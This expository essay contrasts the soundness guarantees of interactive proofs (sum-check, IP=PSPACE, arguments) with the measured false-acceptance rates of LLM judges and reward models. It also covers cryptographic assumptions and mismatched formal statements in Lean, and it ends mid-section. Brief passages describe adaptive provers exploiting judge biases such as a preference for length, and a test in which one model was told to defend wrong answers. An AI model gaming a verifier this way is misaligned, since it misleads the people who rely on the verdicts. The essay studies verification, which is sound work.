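# Soundness against every prover and the empirical robustness of learned verifiers

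## What do soundness and empirical robustness each promise?

An interactive proof is a procedure that lets a computer with modest resources check a claim from a far more powerful party that it has no reason to trust. Complexity theorists have had a precise theory of such proofs since 1985. Checking by trained models is much newer but already common. A language model reads an answer and the reasoning offered for it, then returns a verdict. Either kind of checker can come with a figure for how often it accepts something false, but the figure means something different in each case.

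Suppose a user asks an untrusted system for the greatest common divisor of two long integers a and b, and requires it to return two integers u and v with ua + vb = d along with its answer d. A few lines of code can check this equation and that d divides both a and b. No wrong d can pass, because every common divisor of a and b also divides ua + vb, so none can be larger than d. The error bound is zero. The same user then asks for a proof of a statement that is harder to check, and gives the resulting two pages of prose to a language model that marked 98% of the items on a benchmark correctly. The model accepts the proof. The user wants to know whether this proof is right, but the 98% was measured on other proofs.

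*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) starts from nearly the same problem, in which a student gets the answer 42 from a model that scores 90% on algebra benchmarks and has to decide whether to believe it. *Self-Proving LLMs*, a set of lecture notes by Gozon and Tian (2026), compares the student to a patient who is considering an operation that kills one person in a hundred and who mostly cares about whether they will be the one who dies.

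### Provers, verifiers and languages

The *prover* is whoever or whatever submits a claim with supporting evidence and tries to get it accepted. The *verifier* checks the evidence and accepts or rejects the claim. Theorists write claims as strings of symbols and call the set of true claims a *language*, L, so a claim x is false exactly when it is not in L. For the divisor question, L is the set of triples (a, b, d) in which d is the greatest common divisor of a and b.

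A proof system for L has to meet two conditions, *completeness* and *soundness*. *Interactive Proofs*, a set of lecture slides by Umans, summarizes completeness as "true assertions have proofs" and soundness as "false assertions have no proofs". In an interactive proof, the verifier V may ask questions over several rounds and may toss coins to choose them, so both conditions become statements about probability.

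Completeness: there is an honest prover P\* such that, for every x in L,

Pr[ V accepts x after interacting with P\* ] ≥ 1 − c.

Soundness: for every x outside L and every prover P,

Pr[ V accepts x after interacting with P ] ≤ s.

The number s is the *soundness error*, and c is the corresponding bound on the probability of rejecting a true claim, which many definitions set to zero. Both probabilities are over the verifier's coin flips. In the second condition, both "every"s come before the probability, so the bound must hold even for the worst false claim and the most effective prover for that claim.

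*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives an example of a soundness guarantee. A conference organiser receives a schedule and the claim that it contains no conflicts. The schedule must satisfy J requirements about speakers and rooms, and the organiser picks one of them uniformly at random and checks it against fixed records. A schedule with a conflict violates at least one requirement, so it fails the check with probability at least 1/J. A prover who knows the procedure gains nothing by choosing which requirement to violate, since each is equally likely to be checked. With J = 40, the soundness error of a single check is 97.5%. This is a weak guarantee, but it is still a soundness guarantee because it holds for every conflicting schedule and every prover. Repeating the check 300 times with independent random draws reduces the bound to about 0.05%.

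The definition has two independent origins. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, required that a polynomial-time verifier (one whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of the input's length) accept a false statement of length n with probability at most 1/nᵏ, for every k once n is large enough. The prover in their model has unlimited computing power. The verifier need not trust the prover or know what machine it is; it only needs to trust its own coin tosses. László Babai presented a similar system at the same conference, with King Arthur as the verifier and Merlin as the prover. In their exposition of Babai's system, Babai and Moran (1988) insist that the verifier toss the coins, and suggest that the verifier is perhaps the more important party in a proof.

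The exact thresholds vary between authors and matter little. In Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, Merlin wins with probability at most 1/3 on a false claim, whatever his strategy, and at least 2/3 on a true one. Repeating the game and taking the majority result shrinks the uncertainty exponentially. The 1985 definition averages over the verifier's coins alone, while the journal version, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), includes the prover's too. This difference doesn't matter because, as Gozon and Tian point out, an all-powerful prover can work out its best reply to every possible question and so doesn't need randomness. Interaction does need the verifier's coins, because a prover who could predict all the questions could write out the whole conversation in advance.

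Cryptographers also use a weaker notion, the *argument* or computationally sound proof, in which the bound still holds for every false statement but only against provers with limited computing power.

### What a benchmark score measures

A *learned verifier* is one whose behaviour comes from training on data. Examples include reward models, which score answers for use in training other models; checkers that grade a solution step by step; and *judges*, which are language models prompted to assess an answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) formally defines a learned verifier as a function that takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns 0 or 1. This function has the same form as a simple one-message verifier, but we find out its error rate in a different way.

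The quantity closest to soundness error is the *false acceptance rate*. Take a distribution D over pairs (x, e), where x is a false claim and e is the evidence someone offers for it. Then

FAR(V, D) = the average, over pairs (x, e) drawn from D, of Pr[ V accepts (x, e) ].

Nobody can compute this average exactly, so evaluators collect m false claims with their evidence, run the judge on them, and report the fraction it accepts. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) defines a judge's false-positive rate as the share of incorrect answers it accepts, and computes it separately for each pair of answering and judging models. This is sensible because the answering model is the prover, so changing it changes D.

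The 98% in the opening example is a different measure, accuracy, which counts both kinds of mistake. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 claims, 900 of them true. A judge with 98% accuracy makes 20 mistakes, and if all 20 are acceptances of false claims, its false acceptance rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%. People also quote precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, which depends on how often the prover is right. Because this judge accepts every true claim and a fifth of the false ones, its precision is about 98% on the benchmark but about 83% with a prover who is right only half the time.

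In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one language model defend its answers to multiple-choice questions while a second model challenged the weakest-looking step, over several rounds, before accepting or rejecting each answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one pairing accepted 43% of the answers without any revision, and 97.6% of those were correct. Like an interactive proof, the procedure has rounds, challenges and a verdict, but Sedoc and colleagues state that the formal guarantees do not carry over, since the second model may miss a flaw. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection, the answers that some weaker pairings accepted were no more accurate than those they rejected, or were even less accurate.

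False acceptance rates also vary with the source of the claims. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports results for a version of OSVerify, a checker of written mathematical proofs, with a specially trained component. When allowed to reject at most 5% of valid proofs, it caught 89.6%, 83.2% and 62.3% of invalid proofs on three benchmarks, so its false acceptance rates were 10.4%, 16.8% and 37.7%. An ordinary judge built on the same underlying model, which the evaluators chose to be weak, could meet the 5% limit on two of the benchmarks only by accepting every proof. How the false claims were produced matters too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey, cites a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of synthetically corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

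Small samples also limit what a measured error rate can show. *D3-Gym* (2026), a collection of scientific data-analysis tasks, validated its judge against one person's labels on 52 outputs. The judge and the person agreed on 48, and in the other four the judge rejected something the person had accepted, so the measured false acceptance rate was zero. But the published precision and recall imply that only 21 or 22 of the 52 outputs were bad, and a judge that accepts 13% of bad outputs would accept none of 21 about one time in twenty. Zero out of 21 is encouraging, but it falls far short of showing that the rate is small.

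### What each number ranges over

| | Soundness with error s | False acceptance rate on D |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Every false claim, taken singly | Average over the false claims in D |
| Provers | Every strategy, with unlimited computing power | Average over whichever provers supplied the evidence in D |
| Coins | Average over the verifier's own coins | Average over the judge's sampling randomness, if it has any |
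| Status of the number | Upper bound, from a mathematical proof | Estimate, from m labelled examples |
| What settles which claims are false | The definition of L | Annotators or an answer key |

Soundness and empirical robustness both involve an average. Soundness averages only over the verifier's own coin tosses, which the prover can't control. Empirical robustness also averages over the claims and the evidence, which the prover chooses.

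Two lines are enough to show how much an average can hide:

Suppose D is the uniform distribution over 100 false claims, and the verifier V always accepts claim 100 and always rejects the other 99. V's false acceptance rate on D is 1%, but a prover who submits claim 100 always succeeds.

The 1% figure doesn't help us find claim 100 or show that it exists. The implication does hold in the other direction. If V has soundness error s, then its false acceptance rate is at most s for every distribution D, because an average can't exceed its largest term. We can therefore think of soundness as a false acceptance rate that stays low for every D, including one chosen by somebody who has read the verifier's code. Amit and colleagues state explicitly that their guarantee covers provers with both the verifier's specification and unbounded computing power.

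A bound of the left-hand kind is a *worst-case guarantee*. A *distribution-bound guarantee* is weaker. It is a proved limit on the average error over inputs from one fixed distribution, which learning theory can supply under assumptions about how the sample arose. *Empirical robustness* is weaker again, meaning only low observed error against the provers and attacks that somebody actually tried. Zhang and colleagues ran two such tests, in which they told one language model to defend wrong answers to another, and the second model rejected most of the defences. That is useful evidence about those two models and those instructions. The theorem in the same paper limits the chance of accepting each false claim, with no averaging over tasks, and Zhang and colleagues would admit a model as a checker in their protocol only if its chance of passing a false claim had a bound for every prover strategy.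 The main concern is an *adaptive* prover, which chooses what to submit using what it has learned about the verifier, for instance that it favours long answers. Such a prover moves D towards claim 100, but the soundness condition already covers it because the condition applies to every prover.

The guarantees in the left-hand column also have dependencies. Anyone relying on a verdict also relies on the *trusted base*, which consists of the definition of L, the program that does the checking, the compiler that translated it and the hardware that ran it. A soundness theorem applies to an algorithm on paper and doesn't establish that any of these are correct. Defining L is often the hard part, because many questions people care about have no formal L. Some protocols address this by treating a human judge as an *oracle*, a source of answers that a computation can query but whose workings it cannot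 inspect, and letting the oracle's answers define what is true.

### Why completeness can be an average

A worst-case guarantee is desirable for soundness, but an average-case one is usually enough for completeness. The textbook completeness condition requires an honest prover that succeeds on every true claim, which no trained model will do. Amit and colleagues therefore keep a hand-written verifier with worst-case soundness, but require only that the model usually produce an answer that it can get the verifier to accept, on inputs from some distribution. They call such a model self-proving.

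Their experiment used the divisor problem from the opening example. A small transformer trained only to give answers was right 99.8% of the time but produced no proofs. When they trained it on transcripts of successful proofs, it was right 98.8% of the time, but the verifier accepted its proofs only 60.3% of the time, so at least 38 answers in every 100 were correct but unproved. Adding intermediate steps to the transcripts raised the proved share to 96.7%, with 98.6% correct. At 60.3%, a user would have to discard or re-ask about two questions in five. But soundness doesn't depend on the model's skill, so the low rate gave wrong answers no better chance of being accepted. A failed proof makes the model less useful but no less safe, at least for a user who treats a rejected answer as no answer.

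Gozon and Tian prove in a few lines that the two conditions together give a lower bound on how often the model is correct. Suppose the verifier accepts the model's answer with probability at least 1 − ε over inputs from the distribution, and has soundness error s. An accepted answer is either correct or wrong, and the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. So 1 − ε is at most Pr[correct] + s, and the model is correct with probability at least 1 − ε − s. Apart from sampling error, measuring how often the verifier accepts is enough to establish this bound, so no answer key is needed.

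Soundness limits how often a verifier accepts false claims, but many of the claims it accepts can still be false. Suppose s = 1% and a bad prover proves a correct answer to 1% of questions and lies about the rest as effectively as the bound allows. The verifier then accepts correct answers to 1% of all questions and false answers to about another 1%, so about half of the accepted answers are wrong. To avoid this, s must be much smaller than the share of questions the prover answers correctly, and repeating a sound check with fresh randomness can achieve that with little extra computation.

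A rejection establishes very little. Goldwasser and colleagues noted in 1985 that their definition emphasizes true claims. It requires the prover to be able to show that a true statement is true, but doesn't require anyone to show that a false statement is false. If the prover is complete only on average, a rejected claim may be false, or it may be true but beyond what that prover can prove.

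## Why does an interactive proof not need an honest prover?

A soundness bound covers every prover, including those nobody has built yet, so testing provers cannot establish it. The bound holds because the prover must send its message before the verifier draws the random numbers that decide where to check it, and because, by a property of polynomials, only a few of the possible draws would let a false message pass.

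The standard example is the *sum-check protocol*, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised in 1990. It lets a weak verifier check a sum with far too many terms for the verifier to add up itself. The polynomial below comes from Thaler's textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2023). All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts.

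### Two polynomials rarely agree

A nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots. Each root r contributes a factor (X − r), and the product of more than d such factors would have degree above d. The bound also holds modulo a prime, but not modulo every number. For example, X² − 1 has the four roots 1, 3, 5 and 7 modulo 8.

Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, because their difference has at most d roots. For example, two different cubics modulo 101 agree at no more than 3 of the 101 possible inputs. Anyone who compares them at a random input has at least a 98 in 101 chance of seeing a difference.

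### An honest run

Let g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 2x₁³ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃. The prover claims that g sums to 12 over the eight ways of setting its variables to 0 or 1. The claim is true, and a verifier could easily check it by adding eight numbers. With 100 variables the sum would have about 10³⁰ terms, but the protocol would need only 100 rounds.

In the first round the prover leaves x₁ as a free variable X and sums over the other two:

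g(X,0,0) + g(X,0,1) + g(X,1,0) + g(X,1,1) = 8X³ + 2X + 1.

The verifier checks that this polynomial has degree at most 3, the highest power of x₁ in g, and that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, 1 + 11 = 12. Then it picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 2, and sends it to the prover. The polynomial's value at 2 is 64 + 4 + 1 = 69. If the prover's message was correct, the four remaining terms g(2, x₂, x₃) must add up to 69. This reduces a claim about eight terms to a claim about four. Two more rounds do the same for x₂ and x₃.

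| Round | Prover sends | Verifier checks | Verifier draws | Next value to defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8X³ + 2X + 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 2 | 69 |
| 2 | X + 34 | 34 + 35 = 69 | 3 | 37 |
| 3 | 5X + 16 | 16 + 21 = 37 | 6 | 46 |

At the end, the verifier computes g(2, 3, 6) itself. It gets 16 + 12 + 18 = 46, which matches, so it accepts. This is the only step that requires g, since the earlier ones require only the highest power of each variable in it.

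### A prover that claims 13

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 13. It can't send 8X³ + 2X + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 12 and the verifier would reject at once. It has to send some other polynomial, and that polynomial can agree with the true one at no more than three points. A clever liar makes use of all three. It can send

45X³ + 71X² + 55X + 22,

whose values at 0 and 1 are 22 and 92. These add up to 114, which is 13 modulo 101, so the check passes. The polynomial agrees with the true one at 2, 3 and 4. If the verifier draws one of those numbers, the prover is left with a true claim, answers honestly from then on, and gets 13 accepted.

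Suppose the verifier draws 5 instead. The liar's polynomial equals 21 at that point and the true one equals 1, so the liar must now claim that four terms sum to 21 when they sum to 1. Its next message has to be a straight line, because x₂ appears in g only to the first power, and a wrong line meets the true one at most once. It sends 98X + 12, which meets the true line X only at 3. The verifier draws 10, so the liar must defend 83 when the true value is 10. It sends 88X + 48, which meets the true line 15X + 48 only at 0. The verifier draws 7 and rejects, because the liar's line gives 58 but g(5, 10, 7) is 52.

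In the first round, at most three of the 101 possible draws let the liar escape, and in each later round at most one does. Its chance of escape is therefore at most 3/101 + 1/101 + 1/101 = 5/101, or just under 5%. The strategy above escapes 4.88% of the time, and no prover can do better, so the bound is nearly exact. The same argument holds for any false total.

In general, the soundness error is at most the sum of the highest powers of the variables, divided by the number of possible draws. The MIT lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) use a simpler, looser bound that replaces this sum with the number of variables times the highest power of any of them, which gives 9/101 here.

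A five per cent chance of escape is too high for most purposes, but a larger prime reduces it. With a prime near 2¹²⁸, a dishonest prover still escapes on at most three draws in the first round and one in each of the others, but each draw is now from about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values, so its chance of escape is at most about 1.5 × 10⁻³⁸. The verifier does the same number of arithmetic steps on longer numbers. Thaler reports that practical systems use between 2¹²⁸ and 2²⁵⁶ possible values, which take 16 to 32 bytes each. The prime also has to exceed any value that the sum could take, because otherwise two different totals can be the same claim, as 12 and 113 are modulo 101.

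### What the bound depends on

The bound fails if the prover can predict the verifier's draws. In the honest run, the verifier drew 2 first. If a prover had known this in advance, it could have sent the dishonest cubic above, and the verifier would have accepted 13 with certainty.

Soundness also fails if the verifier does not check the polynomial's degree. Modulo 101, the polynomial 1 − X¹⁰⁰ equals 1 at X = 0 and 0 everywhere else. If a dishonest prover adds it to the honest first message, the result has the right total for a false claim of 13 and differs from the honest message at only one of the 101 points. A verifier that picks a point at random therefore misses the lie with probability 100/101.

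The final evaluation of g matters just as much, because without it the prover could make up consistent polynomials unrelated to g. The MIT notes give a small example modulo 7 in which the prover lies in the last round, passes every check on the totals, and fails only when the verifier evaluates g itself. The prover's original claim was true, so a dishonest prover can get even a true claim rejected.

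The proof of soundness needs fresh random draws, the degree limits and a correct final evaluation, but no data about provers. The same limit on lucky draws applies whether the prover is trying to deceive, has a bug or sends noise. Unlimited computing power helps a dishonest prover find the best cubic, but no cubic has more than three roots. Watching a million earlier runs doesn't help it predict the next draw. If a language-model judge favours long answers, provers can find that weakness and exploit it repeatedly. The lucky draws in sum-check are also a weakness, but the verifier can publish them along with its whole program, because each one helps a prover only if the verifier happens to draw it after the prover has committed to its lie.

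The verifier in sum-check reveals each draw as soon as the prover has answered. Other protocols need to keep some draws secret. Gozon and Tian describe one for showing that two networks of points and links are not the same network with the points relabelled. The verifier secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its labels, sends the result and asks the prover which one it started from. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy carries no information about the choice, and any prover is right only half the time. Even here, the verifier keeps only its random draws secret, and its program can be public. Goldwasser and Sipser proved in 1986 that any protocol with secret draws has an equivalent with public ones, though it takes a few more rounds and more work by the verifier.

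### From sums to PSPACE

Adding up a polynomial's values can answer questions about logic because *arithmetization* rewrites logic as algebra. In a logical formula whose variables are true (1) or false (0), "y and z" becomes yz, "y or z" becomes y + z − yz, and "not y" becomes 1 − y. The resulting polynomial equals the formula's truth value whenever the inputs are 0 or 1, so its sum over all such inputs is the number of ways to make the formula true.

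Suppose the formula has 100 variables, which appear 1,000 times in total. The highest powers of the variables then add up to at most 1,000, and with a prime near 2¹²⁸ the soundness error is at most about 3 × 10⁻³⁶. The verifier checks 100 short polynomials and evaluates the formula's polynomial once. It never looks at more than a tiny fraction of the 10³⁰ possible inputs.

A spot check like the one on the conference schedule would almost certainly miss a lie about one input in 10³⁰. But the polynomials can also be evaluated at inputs other than 0 and 1. If two low-degree polynomials differ at even one 0/1 input, they differ almost everywhere, so checking a random point will almost certainly reveal the difference. Thaler calls such an encoding "distance-amplifying".

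Also in 1990, Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory bounded by a power of the input's length, however long it takes. A typical example is whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. The formula for this question alternates between "there is a move" and "for every reply". Each of these turns into a product of two values, which can double the degree. The protocol works much like sum-check, but with extra rounds to bring the degree back down.

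The converse, that every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE, is easier to show. An algorithm can work out how often the best possible prover would convince the verifier by going through every possible conversation one at a time. This may take exponentially long, but it needs little memory because the algorithm can reuse the same space for each conversation. If the best prover convinces the verifier with high probability, the claim is true. So the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, or IP = PSPACE. Researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than *NP*, the class of problems whose answers have short written proofs that a computer can check quickly.

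Thaler points out that this power needs both randomness and interaction. Without randomness, the class shrinks to NP, and most researchers think the same happens with randomness but only a single message from the prover.

Gozon and Tian remark informally that almost any problem people would dream of solving is in PSPACE. That is true of problems with an exact mathematical definition, but questions that depend on human judgement need a different treatment. The theorem also proves only that an honest prover exists, not that one would be practical to run. In the counting protocol above, the honest prover does about 10³⁶ steps of work.

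### Provers that ordinary computers can run

The MIT notes discuss whether proving has to be harder than computing. In Shamir's protocol, the honest prover needs at least 2^(S log S) steps for a computation that uses memory S, which may be exponentially more than the computation itself took.

Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed in 2008 that the prover's extra work is modest for a large class of computations. Their paper's title refers to "muggles", people without magic, in contrast to the wizard Merlin of Babai's version. In a *doubly-efficient* interactive proof, the honest prover needs only a polynomial factor more time than the computation, and ideally a constant factor, while the verifier needs far less time than the computation.

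Their protocol treats a computation as a circuit, a stack of layers of simple operations in which each layer takes its inputs from the one below. The prover starts with a claim about the output. Each layer is encoded as a polynomial whose value is a sum over the operations in the layer below, so one sum-check turns a claim about a layer into a claim about the next layer down. The last claim is about the input, which the verifier has, so it can check that claim directly.

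For a circuit with S operations in D layers, the verifier's time is proportional to the length of the input plus D times a fixed power of log S. With a trillion operations in 100 layers, verification takes roughly the time needed to read the input once, plus 100 times that power of 40. The circuit has to be regular enough to have a short description, since otherwise the verifier would have to read all of it. The verifier also saves time only if the computation is highly parallel, because D is nearly as large as S when each step must wait for the one before.

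Only the honest prover has to be efficient in this definition. A dishonest prover may have unlimited computing power, and the soundness bound is just as strong. If the prover is a trained model, the designer can therefore plan for an honest prover of realistic ability without assuming that a cheating one has the same limits.

### Soundness that rests on a hard problem

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use the term *statistical soundness* for a bound that holds even against provers with unlimited computing power. Sum-check has it, and so do the protocols of Shamir and of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. Arguments have only *computational soundness*, which holds against provers with limited computing power.

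Gozon and Tian describe a protocol in which the prover wants to show that it can colour the points of a network with three colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. The prover hides the colour of each point in a cryptographic *commitment*, which works like a locked box. The verifier picks a link at random, and the prover opens the two boxes at its ends. If no valid colouring exists, at least one link must join two points of the same colour. In a network with 1,000 links, the verifier picks such a link with probability at least 1/1,000. Repeating the procedure with fresh boxes makes the chance of accepting a false claim as small as the verifier likes.

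As in sum-check, the prover commits, the verifier draws at random, and then the verifier checks. In sum-check, though, the prover has already sent its whole message and cannot change it. Here the prover sends locked boxes, so soundness depends on the prover being unable to change what a box shows. With many commitment schemes, a prover with enough computing power could open the same box to show either of two colours. It would wait to hear which link the verifier had picked, then show different colours at its two ends. It would pass every time, so repeating the protocol would not help.

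People accept this risk because arguments can be much shorter than the written proofs they replace. A post on the sum-check protocol from ZKProof (2020), an initiative to standardise this kind of cryptography, cites strong evidence that interactive proofs in general can't be much shorter. Joe Kilian showed in the 1990s how to build a short argument. The prover writes a long proof in a slightly redundant format, commits to all of it with one short string, and opens only the few places that the verifier picks at random. Silvio Micali removed the interaction by replacing the verifier's random choices with the output of a hash function, and later systems based on their work are now widely used, especially on blockchains. A computational assumption can also reduce the number of rounds. For one class of computations, Chen and colleagues give a statistically sound protocol whose number of rounds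 grows with the depth of the circuit, and a computationally sound one with a constant number.

Sum-check is often the core of an argument. If g depends on a lot of data that only the prover has, the verifier can't evaluate g at the end. So the prover commits to the data at the start and later opens the commitment at the random point. The count of five lucky draws in 101 still applies to the sum-check part, but only if the commitment binds the prover to that data.

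If someone breaks the assumption behind the commitment, a prover with the attack can convince the verifier of any false claim with probability close to 1. Thaler notes that convincing "proofs" of false statements exist in an argument even when the assumption is sound, and the assumption is that nobody can find them. An earlier verdict still counts if the prover lacked the attack at the time. But anyone relying on an old verdict has to ask who had the attack and when, and a stored proof of uncertain date may be a later forgery.

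Many of these systems come with a theorem that any efficient way to cheat would give an efficient solution to a particular mathematical problem. How hard that problem is remains an open question, as *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) points out about public-key cryptography in general. People believe it is hard because decades of attacks have failed, which is empirical evidence, as a benchmark score is. This evidence is much better than most benchmarks provide, because the problem has an exact statement and many skilled people have had strong reasons to attack it, but it covers only the attackers so far.

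### The assumptions in December 2026

Attackers have now become stronger. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to *post-quantum* cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some systems now in use. In a joint statement quoted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), the NSA and two other US bodies said that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". UK officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed and also saw no immediate threat, according to reactions collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

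The agencies haven't said which assumption is in trouble. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, thinks 256-bit *elliptic curves* are likely broken or much weaker than people believed. These curves secure most web connections, and their security depends on the difficulty of the *discrete logarithm* problem, which is to find how many times someone added a point on the curve to itself. His main evidence is the NSA's list of algorithms for operators to look for, which includes every elliptic curve except two larger ones. Hurst is less sure because the NSA already preferred the larger curves in its earlier guidance, so he would expect the same list with or without a new attack. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, who says he was briefed, tells people to assume that anything using elliptic curves or RSA, an older system, is affected. Valsorda thinks RSA might do as a stopgap.

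According to kjfriedo's Slovak news item *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, researchers in Bochum posted an algorithm for the elliptic-curve problem in late October. It runs on ordinary computers in *subexponential* time, which grows more slowly than any exponential in the length of the key. A preprint of 24 November gave a subexponential algorithm that uses no randomness. The title of a commentary by Kanno, *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, translates as "Is it true that ECDSA has been broken?", referring to the widely used elliptic-curve signature scheme. A subexponential running time doesn't settle that question, because such an algorithm can still need more computation than the older attacks at the key lengths in use.

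The replacements had a setback in the same week, when Anthropic announced an algorithm that weakens the mathematics behind two of the main post-quantum standards. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) describes it as a theoretical result. Anthropic says that it breaks nothing in practice, though the company is "somewhat less confident in the math" in the long run. Valsorda draws nearly the opposite conclusion, reasoning that AI companies are evidently attacking these standards and this is the best they have found.

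These warnings mostly concern encryption and signatures, but many arguments use the same mathematics. Thaler describes one family of commitments that relies on discrete logarithms and another that relies on *pairings*, an extra operation that some elliptic curves allow. Pairing-based cryptography is also on the NSA's list, and Valsorda notes that most of it uses groups of about 256 bits. If he is right, arguments with such commitments are sound only against provers who can't carry out the attack. Commitments that use only hash functions don't depend on elliptic curves. Designers usually start with a statistically sound protocol and then add a commitment scheme, so they can often replace a weak scheme and keep the sum-check.

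## Does a sound proof establish the claim that was meant?

In sum-check modulo 101, totals of 12 and 113 are the same claim, so a user who wants the ordinary total may receive a valid proof that doesn't establish it. The soundness theorem still holds, because it only limits how often the verifier accepts a string x outside the language L. Someone must separately check that x and L express the user's question.

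Call the claim the user has in mind q and its formal version x. The verifier can accept while q is false in two ways. Either x is also false and the prover got lucky, which happens with probability at most s, or x is true even though q is false. So

Pr[ V accepts x and q is false ] ≤ s + t,

where t is the probability that a false q ends up with a true x. Better protocols and repeated checks shrink s, but they don't affect t. And t is an average over whatever process produces the claims and their translations, so it has the weakness of any average. If the prover also does the translating, it can pick a true x for every false q.

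The opposite mismatch, where q is true but x is false, does less harm. The verifier will almost certainly reject, and the user goes without a proof they could have had.

### Statements and proofs in Lean

Mathematicians know this problem well from *proof assistants*, programs that check a proof step by step down to the basic rules of logic. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians. Leo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its shared library, mathlib, now contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

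A Lean user writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that the proof establishes the statement. The check is deterministic and, barring bugs in the kernel, has zero soundness error, no matter who wrote the proof or how they found it.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the user meant, though. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about mathematics in Lean, Kevin Buzzard gives two lines of code that define a statement named "FermatsLastTheorem", which is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement is false, even though it looks right and the code compiles. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 is a counterexample. The theorem that Andrew Wiles proved is about positive whole numbers, and requiring a and b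 to be positive fixes the definition.

This mistake makes the statement false, so no proof of it will compile, and whoever is trying to prove it will eventually find out why. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the definition covered only values of n that are multiples of 4. Lean would accept a proof based on Fermat's own seventeenth-century argument, and a reader who looked only at the theorem's name would conclude that the whole theorem had a checked proof.

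### Somebody has to read the statement

For a long time, the statement was a small part of the work of a formal proof. Hales says that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days by *autoformalization*, in which an AI reads ordinary mathematics and writes the formal version. When AI can write proofs this quickly, checking that the formal statement matches the intended claim may be the main job left for people.

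Buzzard suggests a series of questions to ask about any Lean code, particularly if an AI wrote it. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. The second is whether the code compiles, which isn't trivial to check either. His own machine ran out of memory on the 13 million lines, and he told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. It compiled on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic lent him.

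Buzzard applied the question about statements to the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 290 of them came with Lean code. In around 38 of those, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and his impression is that it published before some of the formalizations were complete. He doesn't expect the remaining papers to fail his tests, but he complains that nobody has run them systematically, so the presence of Lean code is not yet evidence for any particular theorem.

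A Lean expert can usually compare two statements easily, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that mathlib lacks. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the *sporadic groups*, the exceptional cases on the list. He says that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

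This evidence is good, but it rules out only some errors. If a mistake in one definition replaced a sporadic group with a different group, the theorem would be false because the real group would be missing from the list, so no proof would exist. But a definition so loose that it admitted extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove, and a successful proof would not reveal the mistake.

### An audit of Lean benchmarks

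Both sorts of error are common in the benchmarks of Lean statements that researchers use to test AI provers. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five of these benchmarks with programs that search for risky patterns. If a statement involves division, for example, a program tries to prove from the hypotheses that the divisor isn't zero, and it reports a finding if it fails. The audit produced 4,833 findings, and for 398 of them a machine-checkable certificate shows a definite fault, such as a counterexample or hypotheses that nothing can satisfy.

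Neither number is an error rate. The audit covered 13 released versions of the five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, so many problems were counted several times. Most findings are warnings that may be harmless. ProverBench accounts for 208 of the 398 certified faults, and 199 of those arise because it introduces statements as *axioms*, which Lean accepts without proof. A prover can "prove" such a statement by citing it, which is a serious flaw in a test but a different one from mistranslation.

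The mistranslations are easiest to understand from examples.

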